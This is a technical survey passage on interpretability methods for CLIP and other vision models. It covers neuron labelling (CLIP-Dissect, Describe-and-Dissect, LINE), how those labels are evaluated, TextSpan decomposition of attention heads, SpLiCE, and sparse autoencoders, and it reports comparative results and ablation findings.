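"Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons" (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and predicts its activation on an image from the probability that each concept is present. The method estimates these probabilities with SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, and chooses the concepts and weights to fit the neuron's activations on all images. For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new images was 0.38 for linear explanations, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN.

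Even the linear explanations are far from complete. When the researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07 for linear explanations and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. A score of 1 means that the model's loss is unchanged, and 0 means that the predictions do no better than always using the neuron's mean activation.

### Does a language model write better labels?

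*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which replaces the word list with generated text. An image-to-text model captions the images and cropped regions that most activate a neuron. GPT-3.5 then writes five candidate descriptions of what the captions have in common. An image generator makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the method picks a winner mainly by how strongly those pictures activate the neuron. The generated pictures help separate what the neuron detects from what merely appeared alongside it in the probing images.

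Crowd workers saw ten images that strongly activated each neuron and picked the best of four descriptions. For ResNet-50 neurons, they chose the description from Describe-and-Dissect 50.89% of the time, CLIP-Dissect 23.11%, MILAN 13.29% and Network Dissection 12.71%.

In this kind of study, raters see only a neuron's top images, so they can judge whether the label fits those images but not whether other images that fit the label also activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on pets. All of its top images show animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does, and raters can't tell that the neuron doesn't activate on bears or flamingos.

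In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore had crowd workers mark which images contained a neuron's labelled concept, then estimated how strongly the concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activation across the whole ImageNet validation set. Marking every image would have cost about $108,000. They reduced this to $720, mainly by showing workers the images most likely to affect the result and correcting for that selection. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two classifiers and limited every method to one description per neuron. The first two columns below use only the workers' answers, while the average also includes estimates that combine those answers with SigLIP's predictions.

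| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

CLIP-Dissect now outperforms Describe-and-Dissect, but almost entirely because of results on the vision transformer. The researchers suggest that language models describe the top images too specifically, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) report in *LINE* that a bug in the original Describe-and-Dissect code affects its results on vision transformers, which may also have contributed to the gap.

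### Evaluations by other groups

CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, the linear explanations and both 2025 evaluations all come from Tsui-Wei Weng's group at the University of California San Diego, so results from other groups are useful. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), from a group based mainly in Berlin, generated images from each label and tested whether they activated the neuron more than ordinary images did. Its main score, AUC, is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random ordinary image, so 0.5 is chance. Across six models, CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN may do worse partly because descriptions such as "similar patterns" are hard to depict. All methods did worse in lower layers.

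Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same kind of test on their own method, LINE. In LINE, a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE has an advantage here because it picks labels using the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, its score fell but was still the highest.

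Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC fails at least one of two basic checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow, while correlation passes both. When the Warsaw group measured correlation with SigLIP's scores, LINE still came first, but Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect. For the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's correlation was twice CLIP-Dissect's. The San Diego group had used a similar SigLIP test on the same layer and found the opposite, with CLIP-Dissect scoring 0.19 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.15. The evidence fairly consistently shows that CLIP-Dissect beats MILAN, but its ranking against Describe-and-Dissect varies with the test and the research group.

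### The word list and CLIP's own knowledge

CLIP-Dissect can only choose labels from the concept list it receives. LINE starts from the ImageNet class names, and for 25% of neurons its language model found a label that scored higher than any of them. One neuron that began with candidates such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" ended up as "weightlifting". A longer list doesn't fully solve the problem, since it also adds words that are hard to interpret. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection over 100 random resamples of the data and found that CLIP-Dissect tended to give abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The penalty for common concepts may contribute to this, because it favours words that CLIP rarely assigns.

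The labels also inherit CLIP's mistakes. If a neuron's top images contain writing, CLIP may score them by the meaning of the words, and the neuron could get the wrong name. The method can also fail on subjects that CLIP represents poorly. Oikarinen and Weng warned that it might not work on networks that classify astronomical images. The user can replace CLIP with a specialized model that has the same two-encoder structure. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) does this with Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for mammograms, and still uses SoftWPMI to match the model's scores to the neurons.

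## Splitting the image representation into parts described in words

CLIP-Dissect names a neuron by what activates it. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt instead described what each part of CLIP's vision transformer adds to the final image representation. That representation lies in the joint image-text space, so they could compare each part's contribution directly with text.

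### The representation as a sum

The class token ends up as its starting value $z_0$ plus everything that the layers have added to it. A matrix $P$ then converts the result into a vector in the joint space. Because $P$ is linear, applying it to the whole sum is the same as applying it to each term:

$$M(I)=P z_0+\sum_{l}P\,a^{l}(I)+\sum_{l}P\,m^{l}(I)$$

Here $M(I)$ is the representation of image $I$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention and MLP layers at depth $l$ add to the class token.

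The attention terms split further. Head $h$ multiplies the vector $z_i$ at each position $i$ by a fixed matrix $W^{l,h}$, then weights the result by the attention $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ that the class token gives to that position:

$$P\,a^{l}(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Every $c_{i,l,h}$ is a vector in the joint space. Adding these vectors over positions gives one head's contribution, and adding them over layers and heads gives one image patch's contribution. CLIP normalizes the class token just before applying $P$. The researchers recorded the scale of this normalization for each image and folded it into $P$, so the sum still holds.

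These contributions are direct effects. They leave out anything a component changes by altering the input to later layers.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which direct effects matter in three OpenCLIP models by replacing the effects with their averages over ImageNet and measuring zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | All MLP direct effects averaged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 points |
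| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 points |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 points |

The MLP layers may still be important, because this ablation leaves their output in place for later layers to use. Averaging out the attention layers gave a similar result for all but the last four. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers averaged those out too. In ViT-L, those four layers contain 64 heads, few enough to examine one by one.

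### How TextSpan describes a head

TextSpan looks for a short list of written descriptions whose directions account for most of the variation in a head's output across images. It works much like principal component analysis, except that every direction must come from a written description.

The algorithm starts with the head's outputs for many images and a large pool of descriptions. It takes the dot product of each description with every output and picks the description whose dot products have the highest variance. It then removes that description's direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

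Suppose a head produces the outputs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images, and the pool has three texts: $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0.8,0.6)$ and $c=(0,1)$. The dot products with $a$ are 3, −3, 0 and 0. Their mean is zero, so their variance is $(9+9)/4=4.5$.

| Text | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4.5 | chosen |
| $b$ | 3.06 | 0.18 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

TextSpan picks $a$ and removes the horizontal direction. Only (0, 1) and (0, −1) remain nonzero, and $b$ shrinks to (0, 0.6). TextSpan therefore picks $c$ second. Without the removal step, it would have picked $b$, although $a$ already covers most of what $b$ describes.

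The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the real pool of 3,498 descriptions. They applied TextSpan to the 64 late heads of ViT-L, and for some heads, the descriptions it selected had an obvious common theme.

| Head | Some of its top descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | charcoal gray color; sepia-toned photograph | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | Counting |
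| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | Shape |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro | Location |
| Layer 20, head 12 | grainy film effect; beach sunset; the number 10 | Unclear |

The top five descriptions for another head, in layer 22, were the letters V, F, D, T and X. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that Basile and colleagues later found letter-reading heads in late layers too. This fits with Dyslexify, which made typographic attacks less effective by ablating heads in the second half of the network.

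To measure how much the descriptions capture, the researchers kept only the part of each head's output along its chosen text directions. They replaced the outputs of the MLP layers and earlier attention layers with averages. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

This simplifies the outputs less than their length of 768 numbers suggests. The matrix $W^{l,h}$ in this model has rank 64, so each head's output can vary in only about 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions can cover nearly all of them. The comparison with other pools is better evidence that the descriptions fit. At every list size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors.

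### Using the heads and patches

If a head tracks location, removing it should make CLIP rely less on a picture's background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. Researchers usually measure accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately.

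The researchers read the TextSpan descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to represent location, and replaced their direct effects with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Gain | Best random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 11.9 points | 52.3% |
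| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 points | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 6.1 points | 37.0% |

The method worked well on ViT-L, raising accuracy on landbirds over water by 25 points and lowering accuracy on waterbirds over water by only one. It did much less for the worst group in ViT-H, waterbirds on land, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell there from 69.8% to 62.3%. Removing random heads also improved ViT-L's accuracy by ten points, so an improvement after removing a head does not prove that the head's label is right. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) gives clearer evidence of this, since removing some single heads from CLIP improved image–text retrieval by up to 1.2% in mean recall.

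Comparing each patch's contribution to the image representation with the text "An image of a dog" gives a map of where the evidence for "dog" comes from. Applying a threshold to this map separates the object from the background, with no training on outlined objects. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-outlined objects, the mean intersection over union was 54.50, compared with 47.47 for the best earlier method tested.

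The segmentation could have failed, because attention has already mixed information between positions by the last four layers, and the vector at a patch's position no longer describes only that patch. Its success suggests that much of the information stays near where it came from.

### Do the roles hold up?

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledged that many heads had no clear role. This could be because the pool lacked the right description, several heads worked together, or a head had no coherent role. People also assigned the roles by reading the lists. After looking at the first descriptions, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This made the pool better at describing the kinds of heads they had already noticed, so the lists can't show how common each kind is.

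Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tried to measure how consistent each head's descriptions are. They took the top five TextSpan descriptions for each late head in six CLIP models and had ChatGPT propose a common label. Three language models then judged whether each description fitted the label, and a description counted only if all three agreed that it did. All five descriptions fitted for 16.7% to 32.8% of heads across the six models. The highest share was for a ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, like the one in the original study. Another 29.7% of its heads had four fitting descriptions. Heads with a clear role are therefore fairly common in that model, though most heads have at least one description that doesn't fit.

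They also tested whether a head's label predicted what the head does. In ViT-B-16, disabling the location heads lowered accuracy at naming the country in a photograph from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Disabling all the most consistent heads usually hurt accuracy more than disabling the same number of random heads. The difference was smaller in larger models, which may spread the same information over more heads. In one exception, a ViT-B-16 model lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10 without its least consistent heads than without its most consistent ones.

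A whole head may be too large a unit. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix $W^{l,h}$ into the directions in which it writes. They described each direction with a few concepts, without running any images through the model. One direction in a layer-22 head matched winter clothing and bare trees, and one in a layer-23 head matched shades of red.

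They then repeated the Waterbirds test on ViT-L. Removing the heads chosen with TextSpan raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0%, and removing only the background-related directions within heads raised it to 70.6%. Removing random directions lowered it to 45.1%. A separate group has now reproduced most of the original improvement. Removing directions instead of whole heads adds only 2.6 points on this test, but a language model chose the directions, so the heads didn't have to be labelled by hand.

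### Following a neuron through later heads

Although the MLP layers have small direct effects, a neuron in one of them can still matter through what later components do with its output. Ablating the neuron is the obvious test, but other neurons often carry similar information and make up for the loss.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore calculated one particular route, from a neuron through all the later attention heads to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this second-order effect is

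$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\;P\,W^{l',h}w_n$$

The number $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, and $w_n$ is the vector of its output weights. The neuron adds $p_i(I)\,w_n$ at each position, and each later head carries some of this to the class token. Each vector $P\,W^{l',h}w_n$ is the same for every image, so the image affects only how much of it enters the sum.

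In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, the neurons' second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Averaging out all second-order effects from layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. Ablating the same layer's neurons in the ordinary way left it at 52.3%, and the researchers attribute this smaller drop to other components compensating.

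Each neuron's effect was large for fewer than 2% of images, and replacing it with its average on the other images barely changed accuracy. A single neuron's effects also pointed in roughly one direction. In layer 9, this main direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variance, but accuracy hardly fell when the researchers kept just that direction for each neuron.

The researchers then wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few text directions. Many neurons mixed concepts. One promoted "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and had its largest effects on images of boats and cars. Such overlaps can make CLIP confuse things that look nothing alike, and the researchers showed that an attacker could use them to fool the model.

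This is compatible with the results of Goh and colleagues, who judged 76% of a sample of neurons interpretable and only 18% polysemantic. Goh's team sampled channels near the output of a ResNet and judged what activated them, while the later study examined MLP units in a vision transformer and described what they contributed to the output. The later study gave examples of mixed neurons but didn't estimate what share of all neurons they make up. Neither study gives a rate of polysemantic neurons for CLIP in general.

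### Describing the whole representation

A user who wants to know what CLIP represents about one image may not care which head produced it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, skipped the components and described the finished image vector $z$ as a sum of a few concepts:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the text vectors for 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. The vector $w$ gives each concept a weight. The first term favors an accurate reconstruction, and the second makes most weights zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 concepts. The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of the joint space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the image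 vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors.

The resulting descriptions kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but reconstructed the vector itself poorly, and were often no closer to it than sums of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to "non-semantic" information in CLIP's vectors. Some of the missing information is certainly semantic, though, since adding the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary considerably improved accuracy on ImageNet, where many classes are species that two words can't describe.

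The weights still have practical uses. Setting the "glasses" and "eyewear" weights to zero reduced zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. "Swimwear" and "bra" were also among the ten most common concepts SpLiCE assigned to the "woman" class in CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. At least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

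### Learning the parts from the model

TextSpan and SpLiCE can find only what their text lists describe. Sparse autoencoders learn the parts from CLIP's activations first, and researchers name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a large set of learned directions $n_j$:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

Training penalizes or limits the number of nonzero $f_j(x)$, so each image activates only a small share of these "features". Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, even where a neuron responds to several.

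Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of ViT-B-32. They set a feature to a high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features had a clear, concentrated effect, and one steered the output almost entirely to "dragon". With a quarter of the features, they could steer the output toward about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the original neurons. Much of this advantage comes from having 64 times as many features as neurons, since a similar share of each was steerable.

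Suppressing features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 22.43% to 24.61%, or to 36.6% with some loss of accuracy in the other groups. The method worked better against typographic attacks, where suppressing about 1% of the last layer's features raised accuracy on Materzyńska's 180 labelled photographs from 54% to 79%. Defense-Prefix reached 83%, and the two methods together reached 88%. Written words seem to depend on a smaller set of features than backgrounds, which may be spread over many.

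A feature can be easy to name and still have little influence on a given answer. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimated each feature's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the image–text similarity $y$:

$$R_j\approx f_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j}$$

They compared the gradient method with measuring how closely a feature's direction matches the text. When they removed features in order of estimated influence, CLIP's score fell faster using the gradient method's order, so that method had better identified what the score depended on. This is also a reason to be cautious about TextSpan's labels, because a head's output can vary along a text direction without determining CLIP's answer for a particular image.

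Most of the features Dreyer and colleagues examined were hard to interpret, although those that activated strongly tended to be clearer. They found more than 220 failure cases by looking for features with unusually high influence on wrong answers. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from text in the image or misleading backgrounds.

In a classifier for skin lesions built on WhyLesionCLIP, two influential features represented a red or pink tint in the image. Adding red to the test images reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, which confirmed that the classifier relied on the tint. After the researchers retrained it with random variation along the red direction, adding red reduced accuracy by only about 5 points.

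### Beyond CLIP

Other vision transformers also add their layers' outputs together, but most have no text encoder with which to describe the parts. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) trained a linear map from each component's output into CLIP's joint space. They kept the maps close to rotations so that a component's strongest features would still be its strongest afterwards.

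They could check the result on DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, because its own class vectors provide a reference description of each component. On average, 18.5% of the top ten descriptions matched the reference exactly, compared with 8% when they used a single map for all components. Many other descriptions were close to the reference, but the converted labels are clearly less reliable than those for CLIP.

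The ablations showed that not all models concentrate their direct effects in the last layers, as CLIP does. Removing the last few layers' direct effects reduced accuracy to zero in CLIP and in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. In models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after the researchers removed more than half the layers. Many components in these models represented the same feature, and some components represented several features. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore scored how much each component contributes to each feature instead of assigning each component one role. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) also found little specialization among the heads of a vision transformer. Contributions to the output were barely more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of units.

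*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes Head Pursuit, which extends the approach to models that generate text. It compares each head's output with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word, and ranks the heads by how well they match a property such as colour or sentiment. Researchers can intervene on the highest-ranked heads to change what the model writes.
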